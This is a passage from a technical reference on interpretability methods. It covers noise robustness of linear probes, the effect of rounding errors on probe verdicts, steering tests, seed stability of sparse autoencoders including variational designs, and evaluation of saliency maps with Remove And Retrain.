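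That distance does not measure whether the network uses what the probe reads. In the two-direction example, every activation is about 1 away from the boundary of the noise-trained probe, whose critical noise is 4.0. The probe (0, 10) reads exactly what the network reads, but the distance to its boundary is 0.1 and its critical noise is 0.39.

The original procedure tried only five noise levels: 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, so it would record these two values as 10 and 1. It also records 10 for a probe that never falls below the threshold, and 0.1 for one whose accuracy is below 60 per cent without noise. An early rise in critical noise may therefore mean only that the probe has started to work. Reblitz-Richardson later raised the upper limit to 100 but did not change the lower one.

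He applied the method to 37 snapshots from the early training of OLMo-2 1B, an openly published language model. The probes distinguished sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from neutral ones such as "She greeted the woman". Their average accuracy reached about 94 per cent by training step 4,000 and then barely changed, while the average critical noise fell from 18.3 at that step to 4.7 at step 36,000. The model's representation seemed to have become more fragile in a way that couldn't be detected from accuracy alone.

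Most of the fall came from the scale of the activations. If every activation becomes eight times as large, so does the critical noise, even though the information is the same. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer to a common size, the average rose from 13.8 to 15.0 over the same period. Rescaling also reduced the ratio between late and early layers at the end of that period from about seven to about two, and he does not claim that the remaining difference reflects robustness.

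A comparison between three fine-tuned versions of the model held up better. One was trained on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Darwin. Their probes reached nearly the same peak accuracy, 74 to 75 per cent. After correcting for scale and replacing the grid with an exact calculation, Reblitz-Richardson found a critical noise of 1.37 for the model trained on repeated statements, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. The evidence is weak, because the 95 per cent interval for its difference from the fables model ran from 0.01 to 0.91. He leaves a repeat with several seeds to later work.

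### Rounding errors in real use

Probes also encounter noise that nobody injects, because computers round numbers as they calculate. The result can depend on the number format and on how many inputs are processed together. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effect on 768 probes for sentiment and spam in three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. He trained each probe under one configuration and tested it under others.

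When the probes were applied to the last token of the prompt, their accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points. Only 0.076 per cent of individual predictions changed. With the 16-bit format bfloat16, changing the number of inputs processed together typically shifted the activations by about 1 per cent of their length or less. These shifts were far smaller than Reblitz-Richardson's rescaled critical noise, which was about 14 times the typical size of an activation, although he studied different models and tasks.

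Generated text is less stable because a tiny rounding difference can change which token the model ranks first, and the model then continues from different text. After the same change in bfloat16, a quarter of the examples had different tokens by the 20th generated token. Across all the configurations Khatri compared, 12.9 per cent of the probes' verdicts at that position changed when the generated tokens differed, but only 0.15 per cent when they matched. Overall, 2.8 per cent of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by an average of only 0.31 points because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Anyone who relies on individual verdicts should therefore measure agreement as well as accuracy.

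The probe was stable, but its input differed between the two runs because they contained different text. Training the probe with more Gaussian noise would therefore not solve the problem. Khatri recommends decoding methods that give the same result for any batch size, or running the finished text through the model again in a fixed way before probing it.

Rounding errors are also distributed differently from injected noise. Khatri found that they tend to be largest in the directions where the activations vary most. If the error variance were exactly proportional to the activation variance, the formula for w_v would shrink every weight by the same factor. The probe would keep its direction, so rounding errors in the training data would not suppress accidental weights in directions where the activations vary little, the way Gaussian noise does.

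### Wrong labels are a different kind of noise

In studies of probing, "noisy" often means that some training labels are wrong, which has almost the opposite effect. Suppose each label y, either +1 or −1, flips with probability η, regardless of the activations. The average label for an example is then (1 − 2η)y. With unlimited data, this shrinks a squared-loss probe by the factor 1 − 2η without changing its direction or adding a weight penalty.

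When data is limited, wrong labels make chance covariances between the activations and the label matter more. At η = 0.4, the real covariances shrink to a fifth of their size, while the chance ones stay about as large as before. An unpenalised probe then amplifies the chance covariances in directions where the activations vary little. Adding noise to the activations can reduce this amplification.

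Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, found this pattern in image classifiers. They trained logistic probes on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using activations from networks pretrained on ImageNet. For EfficientNet-B0, mislabelling 40 per cent of the images cut the default probe's accuracy from 88.8 to 49.0 per cent. Keeping only about 60 of the 1,280 principal components brought it back to 85.0 per cent, so the discarded components had evidently helped the probe fit wrong labels. When they chose the settings using 1,000 correctly labelled images, a tuned weight penalty on all the components reached 85.9 per cent, and the best selection of components reached 84.1.

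How well a probe tolerates wrong labels also depends on the features it is trained on. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary features with sparser ones whose individual dimensions tend to respond to a single kind of image. On ImageNet-100, probes on the two kinds of feature were about equally accurate when trained with correct labels. With 90 per cent of the training labels wrong, accuracy was 34.4 per cent for ordinary features, 45.9 per cent for features from a sparse autoencoder, and 48.1 per cent for features from a network trained to be sparse. Probes can still learn from such noisy labels because the correct label remains the most common one in each of the 100 classes. They tested noise in the images separately, adding it after they had trained the probes on clean images.

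Both studies measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images. That is the right measure for building a good classifier, but it does not show whether the original network uses the directions the probe found.

### Changing the activation and watching the output

To find out whether a network uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations along it and run the rest of the network. They can add a multiple of the direction, which they call steering, or remove the activations' component along it. Adding a large enough vector in any direction may change the output, so *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) compares each steering vector with random vectors of the same length. The output also has to change in the predicted way. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports seven ways of choosing a steering direction meant to make the model's answers correct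 more often. They changed the model's outputs, but none consistently improved its accuracy on new questions.

Emneby and colleagues used a more precise test on Llama-2-7B, a language model. They trained probes to read a named person's birth year, then took the activations for two people and replaced the first person's component along the probe's direction with the second's. If the model uses that direction, its prediction should move to the second person's decade. For comparison, they searched directly for the direction whose replacement worked best.

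| Direction | Error in reading the year | Error after replacement | Angle from the directly found direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Probe with the best penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Found directly | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

Both errors are mean squares, the first in standardised years and the second in decades. The probe without a penalty predicted the year most accurately on its training data, but replacing its component gave no lower error than leaving the model unchanged. The best penalty, which corresponds to Gaussian noise with σ of about 1.1 on every activation, made the probe's predictions less accurate but roughly halved the error after replacement. A much larger penalty made the probe's direction worse again.

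Testing the probe on new examples would have exposed the problem in Llama, where the unpenalised probe's reading error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, but not in a second, much smaller model. In that model, the unpenalised probe still read new examples about ten times more accurately than the penalised one, yet changing the activations along the unpenalised probe's direction had almost no effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on interventions rather than by accuracy.

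Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, reached a similar conclusion from a family of directions:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class and Δμ is the difference between the class averages. Gaussian noise of variance λ leaves the averages unchanged and adds λI to the covariance, so increasing λ has the same effect as training this kind of probe with more noise. In three language models, reading truthfulness and sentiment worked best when the noise was about as large as the typical spread within a class. Steering worked best with noise 3 to 18 times that size. For truthfulness, the best probe direction steered only 21 to 64 per cent as strongly as Δμ when both disturbed unrelated text equally, although for sentiment it steered about as well. Someone who chooses the noise level for accuracy may therefore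 choose too little for steering.

Even a direction that steers well can contain parts the network ignores. In the two-direction example, the replacement test on the noise-trained probe turns (−1, −0.1) into (1, 0.1). The network's output flips from −1 to 1 as predicted, so the probe passes. Changing only a₁ moves the probe's reading from −0.80 to 0.79 but leaves the output at −1. The output flips when only a₂ is changed, although the reading barely moves.

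Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar split in another language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke a truthfulness probe into SAE features and removed some of them while the model judged statements true or false. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the output flipped 13 per cent of the answers. Removing 16 that were prominent only in the probe flipped 6 per cent, though it changed the probe's reading more, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. The shared features had been chosen partly by the output's sensitivity to them, so their stronger effect on the answers is not surprising. When the features were chosen on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the gap narrowed, with the shared features flipping 12 per cent of the answers and the probe-only features 8.5 per cent.

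Testing the parts separately can require activations the network never produces. In the two-direction example, a₁ and a₂ always have the same sign, so changing only one of them can create a combination that no real input produces. Emneby and colleagues cite an earlier warning that such activations can switch on pathways the network does not normally use. They limited this risk by copying only values that had occurred for another person.

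## Sparse dictionaries with random sampling

Unlike a probe, which learns one direction, an SAE learns thousands at once, and which ones it learns depends partly on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations and changed only the random starting weights. Each feature has an encoder direction, used to detect it in the activations, and a decoder direction, used to add it to the reconstruction. They counted two features as shared if both directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42 per cent of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared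 in none of the others. Many of these features had clear explanations, so a researcher with only one SAE would have had no reason to doubt them.

One proposed remedy is to add random noise to the feature strengths during training, in the hope of removing the fine distinctions that vary from one random seed to another.

### Unstable features in a shared region

Most of this research uses TopK SAEs, in which the encoder calculates a strength for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 of these SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Ten times as much training reduced the unstable share only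 to about 8 per cent.

The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing four times as many of them damaged the language model's predictions much less. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the automatic explanations of unstable features, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

The unstable features of one SAE still covered much the same region of activation space as those of another, so their directions were not random, even though the individual directions differed between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data. They placed 80 features in general position in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 with almost every seed, but recovered those in the plane only about a quarter of the time.

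The result is less clear for GPT-2 than for the artificial case. In GPT-2, the unstable features spread over an effective 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. Two regions of that size would overlap considerably by chance, which would account for some of the agreement between seeds.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how close each feature's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features were more stable, although the researchers had expected the reverse because a crowded region seemed to leave more freedom in where to put the axes. Given one stable and one unstable feature from Pythia-70m, the stable one was more crowded 82 per cent of the time. Ranking by how often a feature fires put the stable one higher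 61 per cent of the time, and combining six statistics raised the figure to 87 per cent. All six come from a single training run, so researchers can use them to flag doubtful features without retraining.

Crowded features seem to be stable because they have genuine matches in other runs, not merely because another dictionary is bound to have something nearby. Lim and colleagues compared when the features fired and found that a stable feature and its match in another run had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of 0.03 or less. The plane is therefore unlikely to explain all instability, since features packed into a plane would be crowded too. Both studies gave every run the same data in the same order, which probably makes dictionaries easier to match than they would be in independent projects.

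### The same dictionary with different codes

Agreement between dictionaries is not enough for stable explanations. Suppose two SAEs have both learned the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, and each may use two at a time. The activation (2, 1) is exactly

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1),

but it is also exactly

1 × (1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2.

One SAE could report the first pair of features and the other the second, and both would reconstruct the activation perfectly.

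Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this can happen even when the dictionary is completely stable, and they give conditions that prevent it. Two SAEs must approximately agree on both features and codes, apart from order and sign, if their reconstruction errors are small, the data combine features in enough different ways, and the features used in any two codes, taken together, are nearly perpendicular to one another. The example fails the last condition because (1, 1)/√2 is at 45 degrees to the other two features.

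Nelson and colleagues compared codes using the Jaccard overlap, the number of features in both codes divided by the number in either. On artificial data, their most elaborate design reached an overlap of 0.997 between seeds. On activations from Pythia-160M it reached only 0.375, slightly below the 0.398 of ordinary TopK SAEs, although it reconstructed the activations better. The highest overlap on these activations, 0.631, came from a much simpler change, allowing negative strengths. They suspect the remaining obstacle is that training fails to find the solutions the theory describes.

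### The variational SAE

A variational SAE borrows its noise from the variational autoencoder, an older kind of generative model. For each feature, the encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ instead of a single strength. It then draws

zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ, with each εᵢ from N(0, 1),

keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, and passes them to the decoder. Training minimises

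‖x − x̂‖² + β KL + α L_aux,

where x̂ is the reconstruction of the activation x and L_aux is a small extra term that revives features the SAE has stopped using. The KL term measures how far the distribution of the code is from standard normal noise:

KL = ½ Σ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²).

The argument for this design is about capacity. Noise limits the information that one feature can carry to about

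½ ln(1 + Var(μ)/σ²),

in units called nats, where Var(μ) is the variance of the feature's mean across tokens. If the mean varies exactly as much as the noise, the limit is 0.35 nats, or half a bit. Training should therefore spend the limited capacity on the distinctions that matter most for reconstruction. Suppose one feature responds to commas in lists and another to commas elsewhere. The difference between them would be among the first things to blur, and a single feature for commas could replace both. If seeds differ mainly in how they split such concepts, merging near-duplicates should also make dictionaries agree more often.

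Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the design on a one-layer language model. Their dictionaries had 2,048 features with k = 256, and they trained most configurations with 13 seeds. Their main measure was explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

### No sampling at the default setting

Public implementations fix every σ at 1, and the code then skips the random draw and uses the mean. The last three parts of the KL formula cancel, leaving

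KL = ½‖μ‖².

So the default variational SAE is a TopK SAE with an ordinary penalty on squared strengths. When Baker and Li loaded identical weights into separate programs for the two methods, the losses agreed to within three parts in ten million.

The two programs nevertheless gave clearly different results when first trained. Baker and Li traced the whole difference to five implementation details, including the initial size of the decoder weights and whether the penalty was introduced gradually. Once they had matched all five, the explained variance differed by only 0.0003. Without this check, one could easily have credited the differences to the variational method.

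The penalty slightly favours duplicate features. If one feature carries a component of size c, the penalty is c²/2, but if two features with the same direction carry half each, it is only c²/4 in total. The penalty also makes the SAE use its features more evenly. Adding it reduced the share of features active at less than a tenth of the average rate from about 75 per cent to almost none, but lowered explained variance from 0.900 to 0.846.

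Standard benchmarks gave conflicting results on whether this made the features more useful. For a pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, Baker and Li cut the ordinary dictionary to the same number of working features as the variational one. The variational dictionary then scored better at removing a misleading cue from a classifier (0.102 to 0.020), but worse on a test of whether deleting the features for one class leaves other classes unaffected (0.106 to 0.191).

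### What sampling does to the choice of features

With sampling on and σ learned, explained variance fell from 0.900 to 0.329 at the smallest KL weight tested above zero, β = 0.0001. Larger weights lowered it further. Removing the KL term raised it only to 0.351, so sampling itself caused about 96 per cent of the drop.

Baker and Li then passed the same token through the same trained SAE twice. In a model with a starting σ of 0.22, which explained 0.471 of the variance, the two passes shared about 50 of the 256 features each selected, a Jaccard overlap of 0.109. Two random selections would share about 32, an overlap of 0.067.

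Suppose, for example, that k = 2 and four features have means of 0.3000, 0.2001, 0.2000 and 0. Without noise, the SAE always keeps the first two. With σ = 0.05, the difference between the second and third features has a standard deviation of 0.07, about 700 times the gap between their means, so the third outranks the second in almost half of all draws. The SAE still nearly always keeps the first feature, but the other feature it keeps differs between two passes over the same input roughly half the time.

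The overlap is low because many features lie near the cutoff, where noise can easily change which ones are selected. In an ordinary TopK SAE from the study, the median gap between the 256th and 257th values was 0.0001, while the smallest σ that the variational code allows is 0.05. Swapping only those two features would leave an overlap of 255/257, or 0.99. But if neighbouring values were 0.0001 apart throughout, all 256 selected features would lie within 0.026 of the cutoff. Noise also causes the model to select features that should be off. In the model with a starting σ of 0.22, 24 per cent of the selected features had a mean of exactly zero.

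Baker and Li repeated the test at several noise levels and with JumpReLU, a design that gives each feature its own learned threshold instead of keeping a fixed number of features active. Training steers the average number of active features towards a target of 256. They again added the noise before selecting the active features.

| Starting σ | TopK: explained variance | TopK: overlap | JumpReLU: active features | JumpReLU: explained variance | JumpReLU: overlap |
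|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sampling | 0.900 | 1 | 270 | 0.921 | 1 |
| 0.050 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 270 | 0.785 | 0.709 |
| 0.082 | 0.720 | 0.262 | 269 | 0.771 | 0.722 |
| 0.135 | 0.611 | 0.169 | 268 | 0.707 | 0.719 |
| 0.223 | 0.471 | 0.109 | 331 | 0.635 | 0.553 |
| 0.368 | 0.351 | 0.086 | 203 | 0.467 | 0.320 |
| 0.607 | 0.252 | 0.075 | 122 | 0.340 | 0.263 |

For TopK, reconstruction and overlap rise together as the noise falls, with a correlation of 0.95. A variant that picks the largest values across a whole batch gave nearly the same results. JumpReLU seems to follow the same pattern, but strong noise also changed how many features it used, and a code with 122 features will reconstruct less than one with 270. Among seven settings with similar sparsity (240 to 320 active features), explained variance ranged from 0.68 to 0.79 while overlap stayed between 0.71 and 0.72, so better reconstruction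 did not go with a steadier choice of features.

Baker and Li conclude that noise ruins TopK reconstruction by scrambling which features are selected. Judging by the JumpReLU results, this seems to be only part of the explanation. At the lowest noise level, JumpReLU's overlap was more than twice TopK's, yet it lost 0.136 of explained variance to sampling, almost as much as TopK's 0.151. Noise also corrupts the strengths of the features that stay selected, which could account for much of the loss in both designs. The TopK correlation cannot separate the two effects, since both grow with σ. Selecting features by their means and adding noise afterwards could separate them, but the study did not test this. At higher noise levels JumpReLU kept a clearer lead, so scrambling probably matters more there.

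Users could turn the noise off after training, as they usually do with dropout. Repeated passes would then agree by construction, but the dictionary would still have been trained with unstable choices.

Baker and Li also did not test the original hope about seeds. They used their 13 runs to measure how much reconstruction and feature use varied, but did not check whether the dictionaries contained the same features. Thirteen seeds make the result reliable for this setting, but cannot show whether it holds elsewhere. All the sampling results come from one layer of one small language model, with a single dictionary size and a single target for the number of active features. That target, 256, is unusually high, at half the number of dimensions in the activations. When Lim and colleagues raised k from 64 to 256 in ordinary TopK SAEs, the share of stable features fell from 64 to 3 per cent, and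 69 per cent of the features never fired. With a smaller k, the selected features would probably stand further above the rest, and the same noise might do less harm.

### Noise that marks the unused features

A different combination of SAE and variational autoencoder has given better results. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weakness of the plain variational autoencoder, which fills any feature it does not need for an input with standard normal noise. The decoder has to block this noise by giving the feature a weight of zero, which makes the feature useless for every other input too. As a result, the model uses the same features for every input.

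Their design, VAEase, multiplies each sampled strength by a gate before decoding:

z̃ᵢ = (1 − σᵢ) zᵢ.

A feature in use has σ near 0 and passes almost unchanged, while an unused feature has σ near 1, so almost none of its noise gets through. The noise level therefore indicates to the decoder which features are on, and the set of active features can differ from one input to the next. There is no cutoff at which tiny differences between features decide the outcome.

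Lu and colleagues tested VAEase on artificial data from three separate four-dimensional spaces. It used 5, 4 and 4 features for the three, while a TopK SAE used 10, 10 and 7. On about two million activations from a Pythia language model, it had both the smallest error and the sparsest codes:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Average active features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with a penalty on the sum of strengths | 46.2 | 38.2 |
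| TopK SAE | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| Plain variational autoencoder | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

The counts depend partly on the threshold for treating a feature as active, because the gate makes unused features small but not exactly zero. But VAEase also had the lowest error, which does not depend on that threshold.

These results do not contradict Baker and Li, whose code keeps σ at or above 0.05 and makes a hard selection after adding the noise. In VAEase's theory, the noise in the active features shrinks towards zero as training reaches its best solution, so the benefit comes from the model learning to remove noise from those features.

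One theorem about VAEase is indirectly relevant to seed dependence. Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the many local minima of the SAE loss, solutions that no small change improves. Lu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case, VAEase has one minimum where a comparable SAE can have 2ᵈ, with d the number of dimensions. But their proof assumes that the dictionary's directions are perpendicular and already known, and those directions are what differ between seeds. In their experiments, they did not compare dictionaries across seeds or examine what the features meant.

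### Noise in the decision itself

Baker and Li suggest another way to keep the noise, which is to put it into the decision about whether a feature is on and calculate its strength separately. One existing tool for this is the hard-concrete gate. *DPMA* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, gives the formula

s = sigmoid((φ + ln(ξ/(1 − ξ)))/t),

where φ is a learned score, ξ is a random number between 0 and 1, and t is 2/3. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The method then stretches s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1, so that the gate can close or open completely.

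With φ = 5, the gate is fully open in 97 per cent of draws, and with φ = −5 it is fully closed in 97 per cent. With φ = 0, it is fully open in 17 per cent, fully closed in 17 per cent, and partly open in the rest. The chance of using a feature changes smoothly with φ, so training can move φ far enough from zero for important features that the choice rarely varies between draws. A fully open gate also adds no noise to the feature's strength, whereas sampling in a variational SAE does.

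An alternative is to divide the dictionary into groups and pick one feature from each. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) describes an autoencoder that does this and uses a method called Gumbel-Softmax to add random noise to the scores within every group during training. The paper notes that picking one feature per group fixes the number of active features exactly, without a separate threshold. Neither approach would automatically eliminate near-ties. Baker and Li propose noise in the decision as a research direction but do not test it.

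### Stabilising a dictionary without noise

Researchers can improve agreement between seeds without any sampling. The simplest option is a different rule for sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several kinds of SAE on the same GPT-2 layer, each with 16,384 features:

| Type of SAE | Active features | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on the sum of strengths | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
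| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains a single dictionary to work at several values of k. In this comparison, every gain in stability came with worse reconstruction, though only slightly worse for JumpReLU.

Penalising the weights instead of the strengths has a more drastic effect. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on squared weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of working features common to three seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. However, the penalty left only 1,699 of the 16,384 features working at k = 40, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a better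 dictionary size, but did not train an unpenalised SAE of the smaller size to check.

They also tested steering with single features while the model wrote text. The text changed in the expected way in 13.0 per cent of trials with the penalty and 6.3 per cent without it. These figures leave out 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE, because they had no valid explanation. Counting those as failures lowers the penalised SAE's rate to 8.0 per cent.

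A penalty on squared strengths, like the one in the fixed-variance model, can stabilise a code in another way. When two features have the same direction, a penalty on the sum of strengths is the same however the strength is split between them, so nothing determines the split. A penalty on squared strengths is lowest when the split is equal. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) combines both penalties and proves that the ideal code then changes smoothly with the input. On artificial data with highly correlated features, about 41 per cent of the resulting SAE's features never fired, compared with over 95 per cent for TopK at typical sparsity levels. The proof covers only changes to the input, so it does not imply that training with two different seeds will produce the same dictionary.

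Aligned training ties each feature's encoder and decoder directions together. If w is the encoder direction and d the decoder direction, it requires w · d = 1. Training adjusts an unrestricted vector a, and the method calculates

w = a + ((1 − a · d)/‖d‖²) d.

Multiplying both sides by d shows that w · d is always 1. So if an activation contains an amount c of the feature's own direction, the encoder reads exactly c, before adding any bias or the effects of other features. In ordinary SAEs, many features read from a direction almost perpendicular to the one they write to. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that the requirement made dictionaries from different seeds more similar, usually improved reconstruction, and nearly eliminated features that never fire. They tested it on two language models and measured agreement between dictionaries, but not between codes. They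 also warn that the reported stability of an earlier method, the archetypal SAE, came from giving every run the same starting points.

Pooling uses the differences between seeds instead of trying to prevent them. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Its automatic explanations scored slightly higher than the ordinary SAE's (0.850 compared with 0.818), but its scores fell slightly on both of the benchmarks that disagreed for Baker and Li.

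The new dictionary is stable partly because of how Gerasimov and colleagues chose its features. The more informative finding is that this choice worsened reconstruction so little. Like averaging saliency maps over separately trained networks, pooling requires several training runs, though a modest number was enough. The extra training also made some of the pooled features less likely to reappear in other runs. The researchers take this as a sign that less stable directions can be useful for reconstruction, so a dictionary made only of recurring features may leave out part of what the activations contain.

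## How to tell a faithful explanation from one that only looks smoother

Smoothness is easy to see and stability is easy to measure, but a test of faithfulness must be one that an explanation cannot pass just by being smooth. Several popular tests do not meet that standard. Most of the evidence concerns saliency maps, where researchers have debated noise averaging the longest.

### Removing pixels and retraining

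One natural test removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how far accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that a network that has never seen photographs full of grey holes may fail no matter which pixels are removed. When they greyed out a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a trained ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.5 per cent, so most of the fall had come from the images being unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

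Their test, Remove And Retrain (ROAR), accounts for this by training new networks after every removal. They used a trained ResNet-50 to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour, and trained five networks from scratch on the altered images. They did this for ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). If a ranking is good, the new networks should do badly, because the informative pixels are gone. Two rankings that don't depend on the network, a random one and an edge detector, served as controls. Hooker and colleagues also ran a companion test that kept only the top-ranked pixels, where a good ranking should preserve accuracy.

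The table gives the new networks' accuracy in per cent. With intact images, it was 66.7 on Birdsnap and 84.5 on Food-101. The noise-based methods used 15 noisy copies.

| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, only top 10% kept | Food-101, top 90% removed | Food-101, only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1 | 37.2 | 68.4 | 68.1 |
| Edge detector | 44.3 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 69.1 |
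| Raw gradient | 56.1 | 57.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 64.6 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4 | 55.3 | 8.3 | 73.1 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 55.0 | 15.7 | 74.2 |

Removing pixels in the order given by the raw gradient did less damage than removing them at random, and SmoothGrad's order did even less. On Birdsnap, removing the 90 per cent of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered accuracy by less than two points. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than every other ranking in the table. Integrated Gradients showed the same pattern. Averaging improved Guided BackProp, lowering accuracy after removal from 59.8 to 47.7 per cent on Birdsnap, but its ranking still did worse than random removal.

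### Why squaring helped

SmoothGrad-Squared keeps the variation that plain averaging cancels. VarGrad keeps only that variation and scores about as well, which suggests the variation alone is enough to find informative pixels. Hooker and colleagues add that for many images the mean gradient seems much smaller than the typical gradient, so averaging cancels most of the gradient.

However, the comparison also changes how the ranking treats negative values. Hooker and colleagues ranked raw and SmoothGrad maps by signed value, which puts strongly negative pixels at the bottom. Removing the top 90 per cent then leaves the most negative tenth, and on Birdsnap that tenth was about as useful for classification (65.0 per cent) as the most positive tenth (64.6). The pixels that such a map rates least important are in the middle of the ranking, and neither test isolates them. Smilkov and colleagues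 took absolute values after averaging, so the maps people usually look at rank pixels differently from the ones ROAR tested.

Squaring a single raw map, without any noise, made it slightly better than random. Sign therefore explains much of the raw gradient's poor score, but not why the two noise-based variants did much better than a squared raw map. Hooker and colleagues report no result for a SmoothGrad map squared after averaging. If that map did as well as VarGrad, the sign would have been the problem, while a much worse score would confirm that cancellation removes useful information.

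ROAR may also give a map a better score for placing its highest values side by side. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the picture. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a retrained network can use the pixels that remain to recover much of the information lost from scattered ones, but it cannot do that when the whole bird is missing. The constant disc from the beginning of this reference might therefore do well on Birdsnap if most birds are near the centre of the frame. Neither control removes pixels in a single block, so the results do not rule out this effect.

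### What a retrained network can still use

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar images, but it can make a faithful explanation look wrong. The earlier network with weights (1, 0), for example, was trained on data in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal. A faithful explanation attributes its output to x₁ alone. If we remove x₁ and retrain, the new network learns to use x₂ and loses no accuracy, so the faithful explanation would score poorly under ROAR. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is removed, which is partly why they test several removal levels, and that the retrained network is not the one that produced the map.

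Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label, and fitted a linear model. A shared disturbance, about ten times as strong as the signal, affected all 16 features, and a least-squares model can use the 12 uninformative ones to subtract it. When they removed those 12 first without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy held until they started removing the informative features. They took this as evidence that the test without retraining is misleading, but the 12 features did matter to the original model. ROAR correctly identified which features contained information about the label, which is a different question from which features the original model used.

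The pattern of removed pixels can also reveal the class. Suppose an object appears on the left in one class and on the right in the other. A perfect map marks the object, the test replaces it with grey, and the retrained network classifies the image by the position of the grey patch. Accuracy stays at 100 per cent, so the perfect map gets the worst possible score.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the altered image, then

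I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side limits how accurately any network can classify the altered images. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure, and the second is the information in the shape of the mask. The last term cancels the second if the altered image doesn't reveal which pixels are missing. When a fixed grey value replaces the missing pixels, they are easy to identify, so the last term is close to zero. In the example with two classes, the pixels contribute nothing and the mask contributes one bit, which is enough to identify the class every time.

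Rong and colleagues measured the leak by training a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, with no pixel values. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy with masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, compared with 85 per cent for complete images.

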